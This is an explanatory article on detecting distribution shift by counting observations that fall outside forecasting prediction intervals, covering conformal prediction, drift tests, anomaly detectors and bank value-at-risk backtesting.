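# Detecting distribution shift from observations that fall outside a forecasting model's prediction intervals

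## Prediction intervals, calibration and misses

Forecasts of electricity demand, trading losses or epidemic deaths often come with a prediction interval, which is a range stated in advance with the probability that it will contain the future value. A 90% interval should miss the actual value about one time in ten. If it misses much more or much less often, the process behind the data may have changed since the forecasters built their model. Statisticians call such a change a distribution shift, and counting these misses is one way to look for it.

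Every morning, the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's power grid, publishes an hourly forecast of the next day's electricity demand, and it later publishes the demand it actually served. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, put a 90% prediction interval around each of these forecasts. The intervals averaged 1,017 megawatts (MW) in width, a little under 6% of the forecast, so a forecast of 17,500 MW came with a range of roughly 17,000 to 18,000 MW.

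A prediction interval's stated probability, such as 90%, is its nominal coverage. An outcome outside its interval is a miss, and the miss rate is the share of outcomes that are misses. An interval is calibrated if its stated probability is right, so calibrated 90% intervals have a miss rate of 10% in the long run. Zhai and colleagues found a miss rate of 10.5% over 111,010 hourly forecasts from January 2014 to August 2026.

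### Building an interval from past errors

Split conformal prediction works with any forecasting model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the simplest version. The forecaster fits the model on one part of the data and uses it to forecast a held-out part. The absolute errors on the held-out part, sorted from smallest to largest, are the calibration set. For n errors and a nominal coverage of 1 − α, the half-width of the interval is the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors and a nominal coverage of 90%, that is position 90. If the 90th smallest error is 500 MW, tomorrow's interval is the forecast plus or minus 500 MW.

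The 10% comes from ranking tomorrow's error together with the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If tomorrow is a day like those in the calibration set, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. A miss happens only if the error exceeds at least 90 of the old ones, which puts it in the top ten ranks. The chance of a miss is therefore 10%, and ties between errors can only lower it. A poor model has the same miss rate as a good one, because its larger errors give it a wider interval.

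The argument needs exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the data would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but daily electricity demand does not, because a forecast that was too high today will often be too high tomorrow. Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, call the assumption "hardly reasonable" for time series in general. The New York errors also have long memory, which means that their correlations fade so slowly as the time between them grows that the correlations have no finite sum. Zhai and colleagues proved that coverage can still approach the nominal level in such a series as the data grow, provided the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. The 10% is therefore an approximation for time series, though it is a good one on the New York record.

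Other methods produce intervals without a calibration set. A quantile model estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome directly, and a classical time-series model derives its interval from an assumed error distribution. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) points out that neither approach ensures nominal coverage, although both can be corrected using held-out errors.

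### An average over easy and hard days

The 10% is an average over all days, and the miss rate can differ widely between them. Suppose a quarter of days are very hot or very cold, and heating and air conditioning make demand on those days hard to forecast. A fixed band of 500 MW either side of the forecast might then miss on 25% of those days and 5% of the mild ones. The overall miss rate would be 10%, but 10% would be the wrong probability for both kinds of day.

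Statisticians distinguish marginal coverage, which is this average, from conditional coverage, which would hold for each kind of day separately. In Xu and Xie's example, a doctor's interval for a patient's blood pressure may be right on average over patients of all ages but wrong for the patient in question. Energy forecasts have the same problem. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that the coverage of standard methods differed substantially from the target in the early morning and the evening. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, studied daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, and warned that good average coverage does not imply good coverage in extreme temperatures or at high demand, when a miss can be costly.

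Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one way to reduce the problem, which is to divide each error by an estimate of how noisy such a day usually is. This widens the interval on noisy days. However, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data's distribution.

The 10% miss rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, which matters if nobody updates the interval after deployment. A different set of 99 days would have given a different 90th error, perhaps 460 MW or 550 MW, and an interval that is never updated keeps the width its calibration set gave it. If the errors are independent, the long-run miss rate of an interval built from 99 of them varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. One operator may therefore have a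 long-run miss rate of 7% and another 13% without any distribution shift. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A forecasting model links inputs, such as temperature and day of the week, to an outcome, here demand. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. Such a shift, for example an unusually hot summer, can change the miss rate by itself. If the hard days in the example above go from a quarter of all days to half, the miss rate rises from 10% to 15%, even though demand responds to each temperature as before. If hard days fall to one in twenty, the miss rate drops to 6%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that the miss rate can rise or fall when only the mix of easy and hard cases changes.

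Not every covariate shift calls for action. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. An influx of young adults does little harm, since the training data contain many of them and their risk is easier to predict. A shift to a population much older than the one in the training data would do more harm.

In a concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes, so that the same temperature on the same weekday now goes with a different demand. The French lockdown of March 2020 had this effect. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, followed a model fitted on data from 2012 to August 2019, with the weather, the calendar and recent demand among its inputs. Its average error was 1.39%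 of demand between September 2019 and mid-March 2020 and 4.83% in the first month of the lockdown. The model kept predicting too much because nonessential businesses had closed and the daily pattern of demand had come to resemble a Saturday's. From mid-April to early June the error was still 3.12%. Since recent demand was one of the inputs, the inputs shifted too, so this was not purely a concept shift. Pure cases are probably rare, as Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that the categories overlap.

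Shifts also differ in speed. The lockdown was a sudden one. In a gradual shift, the old and the new behaviour may coexist for a time, with the new one taking over, or a single pattern may change a little every day, as when households install heat pumps one after another. (Cerqueira and colleagues reserve "gradual" for the coexistence and call the continuous form "incremental".)

Recurring change is harder to classify. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example, whereas *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) argues that a predictable cycle, such as summers being hotter than winters every year, is part of the process and not a shift. For prediction intervals, the answer depends on the calibration set. A calibration set of 99 spring days contains no summer data, so summer conditions are new, whereas the two full years used in the main New York analysis include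 two summers.

### How a shift alters the miss rate

If the errors for the earlier interval of plus or minus 500 MW follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and 10% of them fall outside the interval, their standard deviation is about 304 MW. The miss rate after a change is then simple to calculate.

| Change in the errors | Misses below the interval | Misses above it | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
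| None | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Demand is on average 300 MW lower than forecast | 25.5% | 0.4% | 26% |
| Standard deviation grows by half | 13.6% | 13.6% | 27% |
| Standard deviation shrinks by a third | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

A shifted mean and a larger spread give almost the same miss rate here, but the shifted mean puts nearly all the misses on one side. An operator can therefore tell them apart only by recording the direction of each miss. A smaller spread produces too few misses. The intervals remain safe but are wider than they need to be, so the operator may be paying for unnecessary reserve capacity.

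The French lockdown moved the mean a lot. Before it, the model's root-mean-square error was 1,085 MW, which implies a 90% interval of about ±1,800 MW if errors are normal. In the first month of the lockdown, the root-mean-square error was 2,961 MW, so a typical error would have fallen well outside that interval. In a similar case in New York, the median forecast error moved by about 2.5 percentage points in January 2005, according to Zhai and colleagues, who left out the earlier years for that reason. The half-width of their later intervals was about 2.9% of the forecast. If an interval of that width were frozen and errors were normal, such a move would raise the miss rate from 10% to about 41%.

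Errors can also grow after a sudden change even when forecasters know about it and try to adapt. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compared published day-ahead forecasts for Germany and California in April 2019 and April 2020 and found significantly larger errors in 2020, after a month of adjustment.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) built 90% prediction intervals for the daily volatility of stocks. Their comparison method used the last 1,250 trading days for calibration and held the nominal level fixed. Its coverage, averaged over two-year windows, moved far from 90%, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. They tested twelve stocks and displayed four in which the failure was clear, so the results show how large the effect can be but are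 weak evidence of how common it is. Their own method adjusts the interval's level after each outcome, which pulls the miss rate back towards 10% and so removes much of the signal of a shift.

### What an unusual miss rate can mean

A single miss is little evidence of distribution shift. If misses are independent, a calibrated 90% interval has a 65% chance of producing at least one in ten days, and an interval that never missed would be badly calibrated. Monthly counts also vary by chance. The expected number of misses in 30 days is three, but even when the process has not changed, about 7% of such months will have six or more and about 4% will have none. Monitors therefore use tests that accumulate misses over time.

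If the miss rate over a longer period is clearly unusual, the process may have changed, the interval may never have been calibrated, or the result may still be chance. Misses are useful for detecting distribution shift only to the extent that one can rule out the last two explanations.

The timing of misses helps distinguish poor calibration from distribution shift. Intervals that were wrong from the start should have an unusual miss rate from the start, whereas a shift should change the miss rate only once it begins. Both patterns appear in the Victorian electricity data. Wang and Hyndman found that the intervals derived from their regression model's own assumptions contained the outcome too often throughout the test period. Several conformal methods, including ordinary split conformal prediction, instead had too many misses in many of the 100-day windows after September 2014. We would expect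 this later onset if the process had changed, but the timing does not show what changed. An operator needs a record of misses from a period when the process was stable to make this comparison, and a newly deployed model has none.

A large enough departure from nominal coverage rules out chance but does not identify the cause. *SteelAgent* (2026) tested 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel, using different ways to choose the held-out data. Coverage was 91.0% in the best case but only 37.6% when the held-out data were an entire source that the model had not seen. *SteelAgent* suggests that a running estimate of coverage could flag such a shortfall for investigation, but notes that coverage alone does not identify the type of shift.

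The New York record is an ordinary case in which it is hard to judge whether the distribution shifted. The miss rate was close to 10% over the whole period, but it was 16.7% in 2016 and 6.6% in 2019. If misses in different hours were independent, chance would move a year's rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, and both years' rates would be overwhelming evidence of a shift. But the misses are far from independent, because the errors persist. Zhai and colleagues model all the years from 2014 to 2026 as one stationary process with long memory, which can produce a run of bad months without any change in the process. The yearly miss rates are compatible with this model, but also with a real shift in 2016 that the intervals then absorbed because the calibration set moved forward every day.

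## How watching for misses differs from drift tests and anomaly detectors

Operators can monitor a deployed forecaster by counting misses, testing whether its inputs have changed, tracking its errors, or flagging single values that look strange. These methods respond to different events, so the wrong choice can produce frequent alarms about harmless changes or no alarm about a harmful one.

| Monitor | Data it uses | Needs the outcome? | Standard of comparison | Meaning of an alarm |
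|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on inputs | Temperature, calendar and other inputs | No | Inputs from the training period | The inputs have changed |
| Detector on the error stream | Whether each prediction was wrong, or by how much | Yes | The model's own earlier errors | The model's errors have changed |
| Point anomaly detector | One value or one forecast error | Only if it uses forecast errors | Values known to be normal | This value is unusual |
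| Monitor of the miss rate | Whether each outcome fell outside its interval | Yes | The nominal miss rate, such as 10% | The stated probability is wrong |

### Tests on inputs

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. An analyst divides an input into bands and compares each band's share of the training data, q, with its share of recent data, P. The index is the sum of (P − q) × ln(P/q) over all bands. Suppose 5% of the hours in the training data were hotter than 30°C, but 40% of this month's hours are. The hot band contributes 0.35 × ln 8, or about 0.73, and the remaining hours contribute 0.16, for an index of 0.89. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The index becomes infinite if a band is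 empty in only one of the two samples.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the old and new data directly, without bands. For every temperature, it compares the share of hours at or below that temperature in the two data sets, and its statistic is the largest gap between the shares. The gap that counts as significant shrinks as the amount of data grows, so in a large data set almost any difference is significant. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 0.19 for two samples of 100 independent values. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) gives a threshold of only 0.0033 for two samples of 332,000.

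While the KS test handles one input at a time, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many inputs jointly. It scores how similar pairs of observations are, from close to zero for very different hours to close to one for nearly identical ones. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the old data, plus the average within the new data, minus twice the average between old and new. It is near zero if both samples come from the same distribution. The analyst shuffles observations between the old and new samples many times and recalculates the discrepancy each time to see how large it could be by chance. MMD can detect, for example, that hot hours have become more humid, even if temperature and humidity each have the same distribution as before.

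*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) lists two main advantages of such tests: they need no outcomes, and they can detect a change before it affects performance. Their main weakness is false alarms. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (Mougan and Nielsen, 2022) points out that shifting an input that is pure noise changes the input distribution but should not make the model worse. Seasons also cause false alarms, since a test that compares July's temperatures with those of a whole training year will raise an alarm every July.

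An alarm can still be a useful start to an investigation. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to detect shifts in data sets and found that two-sample tests worked best when a trained classifier first condensed the inputs. They also found that a second classifier, trained to distinguish old data from new, helped to characterise a shift and judge whether it was harmful.

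### Detectors on the error stream

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the drift detection method (DDM), which tracks a classifier's error rate. After i predictions with an error rate of p, the standard deviation of that rate is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM stores p and s from when p + s was lowest. It warns of drift when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard deviations, and declares drift at three.

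One can also apply DDM to misses instead of classification errors. After 1,000 hours with a steady miss rate of 10%, s is 0.95 percentage points, so the drift level is 12.8%. If the miss rate then doubles to 20%, p + s reaches that level after about 240 more hours, assuming that misses arrive at exactly the average rate. After 10,000 steady hours, detection would take about 640 hours, because the longer history dilutes the new misses. DDM detects only increases, so it would never report too few misses.

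The Page-Hinkley test can use the size of each error. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a running sum to which each new error adds its excess over the average so far, minus a tolerance δ. The test raises an alarm when the sum rises more than λ above its lowest point. Suppose absolute errors have averaged 250 MW, δ is 50 MW and λ is 2,000 MW. An hour with an average error lowers the sum by 50 MW. If errors grow to 400 MW, each hour adds about 100 MW, and the alarm comes after about 20 hours. A larger λ gives fewer false alarms but may miss some changes.

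ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and compares its older part with its newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part. It sets the threshold for this difference using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values in a known range is likely to stray from its expected value. The threshold shrinks as the two parts get longer. ADWIN can detect a fall in the miss rate as well as a rise.

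All three methods compare a model with its own past. If a model's 90% intervals have missed 25% of observations since the first day, the methods would detect no change. A monitor that compares the miss rate with the expected 10% would raise an alarm, but the cause would be poor calibration, not a shift.

### Point anomaly detectors and forecast bands

A point anomaly detector scores how unusual each observation is and flags high scores. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, convert the score into a conformal p-value. They count how many of a set of normal observations score at least as high as the new one, add one, and divide by the size of the set plus one. A detector that flags p-values of 5% or less will on average flag up to one in twenty normal observations, which is up to 36 false flags in a 30-day month of hourly data.

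If the score is the absolute forecast error and the detector flags p-values of 10% or less, it flags exactly the hours that fall outside a 90% split conformal interval, described in the previous section, because both rules rank the new error among the past ones.

The difference is in how people use the flags. An engineer looking for faulty readings investigates each flagged hour, while someone monitoring the model counts the flagged hours and checks whether there are too many or too few. Hennhöfer and colleagues similarly note that an isolated small p-value may be a passing anomaly, whereas a sustained run is better evidence that the process has changed.

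Commercial anomaly detectors often use forecast bands in this way. One example is a function in BigQuery, Google Cloud's data warehouse. According to Google Cloud's *The AI.DETECT_ANOMALIES function*, it flags any value whose anomaly probability exceeds a threshold, 0.95 by default, and the same threshold determines the band's lower and upper bounds. With the default setting, a flagged value is therefore in effect a miss of a 95% prediction interval. Google Cloud's tutorial *Detect anomalies in multiple time series with the TimesFM model* applies the function to a city's bike-share trips. TimesFM, a forecasting model, uses the trips from July 2017 to produce a band for each hour of August, and the results list the band's bounds and whether the hour is an anomaly.

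August has 744 hours, so a calibrated 95% prediction band would flag about 37 of them even if nothing unusual happened. Someone using the band to detect anomalies would treat each flagged hour as unusual, just as public health agencies usually treat a miss as a possible outbreak. A person monitoring the model would instead expect about 37 flags, and would suspect the model if there were 100 or none. The same output can serve both purposes if the user also records the share of flagged hours.

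### Monitors of the miss rate

A miss-rate monitor records a one for each miss and a zero otherwise, then tests whether misses are too frequent or too rare for the nominal coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses the gap between actual and nominal coverage over a block of time to detect shifts. It also explains why a monitor should examine more than one block. If the distribution shifts back and forth, equally long periods with 16% and 4% misses average out to 10%, which matches a nominal coverage of 90%, so a count from a single starting date may not reveal the shifts.

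*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tests repeatedly as outcomes arrive while controlling the false alarm rate. The method works with any bounded loss. One application in the paper is prediction sets, where the loss can be one for a miss and zero otherwise.

The designer must also decide whether too few misses should cause an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if the model's average loss rises too far above its nominal level. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tests for any change in the probability integral transform, which is the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome, so it may also raise an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated. For a grid operator,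 alarms for both too many and too few misses seem preferable, since intervals that are too wide cost money.

### A heat wave, a new tariff and a failed meter

Suppose an operator forecasts hourly demand from temperature and the calendar, using the earlier 90% interval of plus or minus 500 MW. The operator runs all four monitors, and the anomaly detector uses forecast errors.

| Event | Tests on inputs | Error-stream detectors | Point anomaly detector | Miss-rate monitor |
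|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat wave, errors as before | Alarm | No alarm | Usual number of flags | No alarm |
| New tariff | No alarm | Alarm | Many flags | Alarm |
| Meter fails for one hour | No alarm | Depends on the method | One extra flag | No alarm |

If temperatures during the heat wave match those in the PSI example, the index is 0.89, far above the alarm limit of 0.25. The inputs have shifted, but the forecasts are as good as before, so the operator has no reason to retrain the model. At most, the alarm is a reason to check how much hot weather the training data contain. An anomaly detector that used demand alone would probably flag the hottest afternoons. The detector in the example probably would not, because it uses forecast errors and the forecasts already allow for the heat.

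The new tariff raises the price of electricity in the early evening, and households respond by running appliances later. Demand is now on average 300 MW below the forecast for three hours and 300 MW above it for the next three. Temperatures and the calendar have not changed, so tests on these inputs do not detect the change in demand. If recent demand were also an input, as in the French model, they might raise an alarm. The operator needs to update the model, so the detectors that use outcomes are the right ones in this case.

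How quickly each method reacts depends on the data the operator gives it. With normally distributed errors, the miss rate rises from 10% to 26% in the six affected hours but only to 14% over the whole day, so counting evening misses separately would give a much clearer signal. A Page-Hinkley test should use absolute errors, whose average rises from about 240 MW to 350 MW in those hours, because signed errors would cancel out over the day. The point anomaly detector would flag many evening hours, but somebody would have to notice the pattern.

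When the meter fails, recorded demand is 3,000 MW too low for an hour. Only the point anomaly detector should react. The failure adds one miss to the 72 expected in a 30-day month, which barely changes the miss rate. But it would add about 2,700 MW to the Page-Hinkley sum in the earlier example, more than the 2,000 MW needed for an alarm. The *Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* reports a similar difficulty in forecasting fuel flow in an industrial boiler, where one-sided outliers are easy to mistake for changes. Counting misses treats an error of 3,000 MW the same as one of 501 MW. This protects the miss rate from single extreme readings, but it discards information that could help detect a real change sooner.

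### Do input shifts predict bad forecasts?

Monitors that use outcomes have to wait for them. The wait is about a day for a day-ahead demand forecast, but the models that Eck and colleagues studied at IBM predicted average sales over seven days, so each error was known only a week later. Tests on inputs can run as soon as the forecast is made, so they would be a valuable early warning if input shifts reliably preceded bad forecasts.

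Eck and colleagues looked for such a link in March 2022, using three sales-forecasting models for real supply chains. The largest data set had 270 million possible combinations of product and location. Every KS test on inputs and predictions was highly significant, but forecast errors were stable. In one case, a KS distance of 0.065 between predicted sales at training and later gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, although the change had no practical importance. The study is good evidence that these tests can raise alarms without any loss of accuracy. But it followed each model for less than a month and none of them deteriorated, so it could not show whether the tests would have warned of a real failure.

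The data in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) contained real failures. Lee studied eight supply-chain classification tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms, through the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested them on later records. Because the outcomes were classes and not numbers, the models produced prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the true one with a probability of 90%. A miss is a true class that is not on the list.

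Across eight tasks, the coverage loss, averaged over 50 models per task, ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms but stayed at 99.9% for the sales office. Lee also applied PSI, MMD and a test based on a classifier trained to tell old records from new. All three flagged all eight tasks, and their rank correlation with the coverage loss was at most 0.19.

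Lee set the PSI threshold at 0.002 instead of the usual 0.1, so it is not surprising that PSI flagged everything. The estimated correlation of 0.19 is also very imprecise because it is based on eight tasks, and the true value could plausibly be 0.7.

The differences between models for the same task are more convincing. Fifty models that differed only in their random seed were trained to predict an order's shipping point. Their median coverage was 89.9%, but the mean was only 72.7% because a minority failed badly. A test on the inputs gives the same result for all 50, so it cannot identify the ones that fail.

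A count of misses would have identified them once the true classes were known, provided it was compared with a suitable baseline. The miss rate recorded during validation would have been a better baseline than the nominal 10%. The sales-office sets had a miss rate of about 0.1% both before and after the shift, so comparing it with 10% would have raised an alarm about a task on which almost nothing had changed.

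The size of Lee's losses may not carry over to forecasting. In two of the three worst tasks, the model relied mainly on the sales document number, and hardly any of those numbers appeared in both the old and new data. A demand model that relies on temperature and the calendar does not have this weakness.

### Another meaning of "coverage"

In 2023, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed "coverage-based detection" in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. The method is for classifiers that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage here means the share of inputs that they answer, so the method does not count misses. It sets ten thresholds and uses data from before deployment to calculate a lower bound on coverage at each one. If a classifier should answer at least 80% of images at some threshold but answers only 60% of the recent ones,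 this is evidence of a shift.

The method needs no labels because it doesn't check whether the answers are right, so it is closer to a test on inputs than to a monitor of the miss rate. The same is true of Mougan and Nielsen's monitor for regression models, which uses the uncertainty in the prediction intervals rather than the outcomes that fall outside them.

Such methods depend on a model becoming less certain when its predictions get worse. But in Lee's three worst tasks, average confidence rose after the shift, while coverage fell below 22%. The main version of coverage-based detection tests for falling confidence, so it would probably have raised no alarm. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also describe a version with upper bounds, which might have detected the rise.

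## The record of banks: counting losses beyond a predicted limit

Banks with large trading businesses have counted their misses under international rules since the late 1990s, and a high count costs them money. Their record shows how a simple miss-rate monitor works in practice, including when markets changed suddenly in March 2020.

### Value at risk and the 250-day count

A bank's value at risk (VaR) is a loss that it expects to exceed only with a small stated probability. A one-day 99% VaR of $50 million amounts to a one-sided 99% prediction interval for the next day's trading result. The interval contains any gain and any loss of up to $50 million. A loss of $60 million would be a miss, which banks call an "exception". An accurate model should miss on 1% of days, or about 2.5 times in 250 trading days, which is roughly a year.

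The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced its counting rule in 1996. Under the current version, in the committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank is in the green zone if it has up to four misses in the past 250 trading days, the amber zone if it has five to nine, and the red zone if it has ten or more. The count sets a multiplier for the capital that the bank must hold against trading losses. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, a Federal Reserve study by Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), reports that the United States had its own multipliers in 2021.

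| Misses in 250 days | Zone | Basel multiplier | US multiplier (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 3.40 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 3.50 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 3.65 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 3.75 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The US multipliers apply to VaR plus a second VaR calculated from a period of market stress, while the Basel multipliers apply to a measure based on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Both sets rise by almost the same proportions. Five misses raise the multiplier by 13%, and ten raise it by a third.

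Five misses in 250 days suggest a true coverage of 98%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a 99% limit is about 13% higher than a 98% limit, so the 13% increase in the multiplier roughly makes up the difference. Real trading results have more extreme losses than a normal distribution, and the Committee took this into account when it set the increments.

The rule must also define the outcome. A bank's portfolio changes during the day, but its VaR is based on the positions it held the evening before. Banks therefore calculate a hypothetical result, which is what those positions would have gained or lost without any trading. The Basel rule counts misses separately for hypothetical and actual results and uses the larger count, whereas the US rule that Abboud and colleagues describe uses only hypothetical results. The Basel rule also counts a miss on any day when the bank cannot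 calculate a result or a VaR, so a high count may partly reflect computer problems.

### The two error rates of a count

A supervisor who raises an alarm at a fixed number of misses can reject an accurate model or pass an inaccurate one. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each error over 250 days, assuming that misses are independent.

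| Alarm at | Rejects an accurate model (99% coverage) | Passes a model with 98% coverage | Passes one with 97% | Passes one with 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more misses | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more misses | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more misses | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

If the alarm is set at five misses, an accurate model triggers it 10.8% of the time. In early 2020, the US rule applied to 32 bank holding companies, so three or four would have had five or more misses in a typical year even if all their models were accurate. A model with 98% coverage misses twice as often as it should, but it doesn't trigger the alarm in 43.9% of cases. Raising the threshold to ten misses almost eliminates false alarms, but then a model that misses five times as often as it should still avoids the alarm about one year in five.

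Limits with 97% and 99% coverage can differ substantially. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) notes that, with normally distributed results, a 97% limit is 1.88 standard deviations and a 99% limit is 2.33, which makes the accurate 99% limit nearly 25% higher.

The Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both errors low, so it chose three zones. A green result is consistent with an accurate model. An amber result could come from an accurate or an inaccurate model, and the supervisor should ask the bank for more information. Under the 1996 framework, the bank had to show that its model was sound to avoid a higher multiplier. Ten misses are so unlikely with an accurate model that a red result generally leads to an automatic increase in the multiplier.

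More data would reduce both errors. With 1,000 days and an alarm at 16 misses, the chance of rejecting an accurate model would be about 5%, and the chance of passing one with 98% coverage about 15%. But the count would cover four years, so a recent change would have less influence on it.

Even the 250-day count is slow to detect a change. Suppose it stands at the usual 2.5 misses when the true miss rate rises from 1% to 3%. On average, each new day adds 0.03 misses and the day that drops out of the window removes 0.01, so the count takes 125 trading days, or half a year, to reach five. A burst of misses also stays in the count for a year, even if the bank has since fixed its model.

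The Committee applies a much looser threshold to individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 misses of its 99% limit or more than 30 of its 97.5% limit in a year. A desk whose 99% limit covers only 95% of days still has a 52% chance of having no more than 12 misses of that limit in a year.

### Testing the count and the clustering

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave the standard test of whether a miss rate matches its nominal value. If x of n days are misses, the observed miss rate is r = x/n. With a nominal miss rate of p, the test statistic is

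LR = 2 × [x ln(r/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The likelihood-ratio test compares how well the observed and nominal rates of misses, days when the loss exceeds the predicted limit, fit the data. If misses are independent and the nominal rate is right, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 250 days and a nominal rate of 1%, five misses give 1.96, six give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the test rejects the model when there are seven or more misses.

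Unlike the Basel count, Kupiec's test can also reject a model for having too few misses. A year with no misses gives a statistic of 5.03, which is high enough to reject the model at the 5% level, yet an accurate model has an 8.1% chance of such a year. Because the chi-squared approximation is poor when misses are this rare, the true probability of a false alarm is about 9.5% instead of 5%.

The test ignores the order of the misses, so four misses in a year give a statistic of only 0.77 whether they are months apart or on consecutive days. Christoffersen's *Evaluating interval forecasts* (1998) argued that when volatility changes over time, intervals need conditional coverage, meaning that the probability of a miss should be 1% whatever happened the day before.

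Christoffersen's test of clustering compares the miss rate on days that follow a miss, b, with the rate on days that follow an ordinary day, a. Let c be the miss rate over all these days. Among the days after an ordinary day, let n₀₁ be the number of misses and n₀₀ the number of other days. The corresponding numbers after a miss are n₁₁ and n₁₀. The statistic is

LR = 2 × [n₀₀ ln((1 − a)/(1 − c)) + n₀₁ ln(a/c) + n₁₀ ln((1 − b)/(1 − c)) + n₁₁ ln(b/c)],

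where a term with a count of zero is zero. The 5% threshold is again 3.84. Adding Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of the count and the clustering, with a threshold of 5.99.

Suppose a bank's four misses fall on days 101 to 104. Three of the four days after a miss are also misses, so b is 75%, while a is 0.4%. The clustering statistic is 23.5, far above 3.84, and the joint statistic is 24.3. If the four misses are months apart, the clustering statistic is 0.13. The Basel count would put the bank in the green zone in both cases.

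Clustering is evidence that the limits were too low for a time, but the process may not have changed. Markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods, and a model that reacts slowly to ordinary turbulence will also have clusters of misses. Overlapping forecast periods can also cause clustering when forecasts reach several days ahead, but one-day forecasts don't have this problem.

The test can also easily miss a cluster in which no two misses fall on consecutive days. If the misses fall on days 101, 103, 105 and 107, the statistic is 0.13 again. Pajhede (2017), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, notes that Christoffersen's tests often fail to reject faulty models in simulations with realistic market data, and connects this to dependence over more than one day.

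### Sequential tests and comparisons between models

Both tests are designed to be run once on a fixed amount of data. But supervisors receive new results every trading day and want to know about a problem early. Hoga and Demetrescu (2023), in *Monitoring Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Forecasts*, also point out that a one-off test does not show when the forecasts became inadequate. They developed tests that a bank can update with each new result.

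*E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2022) proposed a sequential test based on e-values. An e-value is the payoff of a bet that costs one unit and returns at most one unit on average if the limits are adequate. For a 99% limit, the bet pays 100 units on a miss and nothing otherwise. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit and stakes part of their wealth every day. If the limits are too low, misses occur on more than 1% of days and the wealth tends to grow. If the limits are adequate, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 10 units is at most 10%, so the supervisor can check it every day and raise an alarm if it reaches that level.

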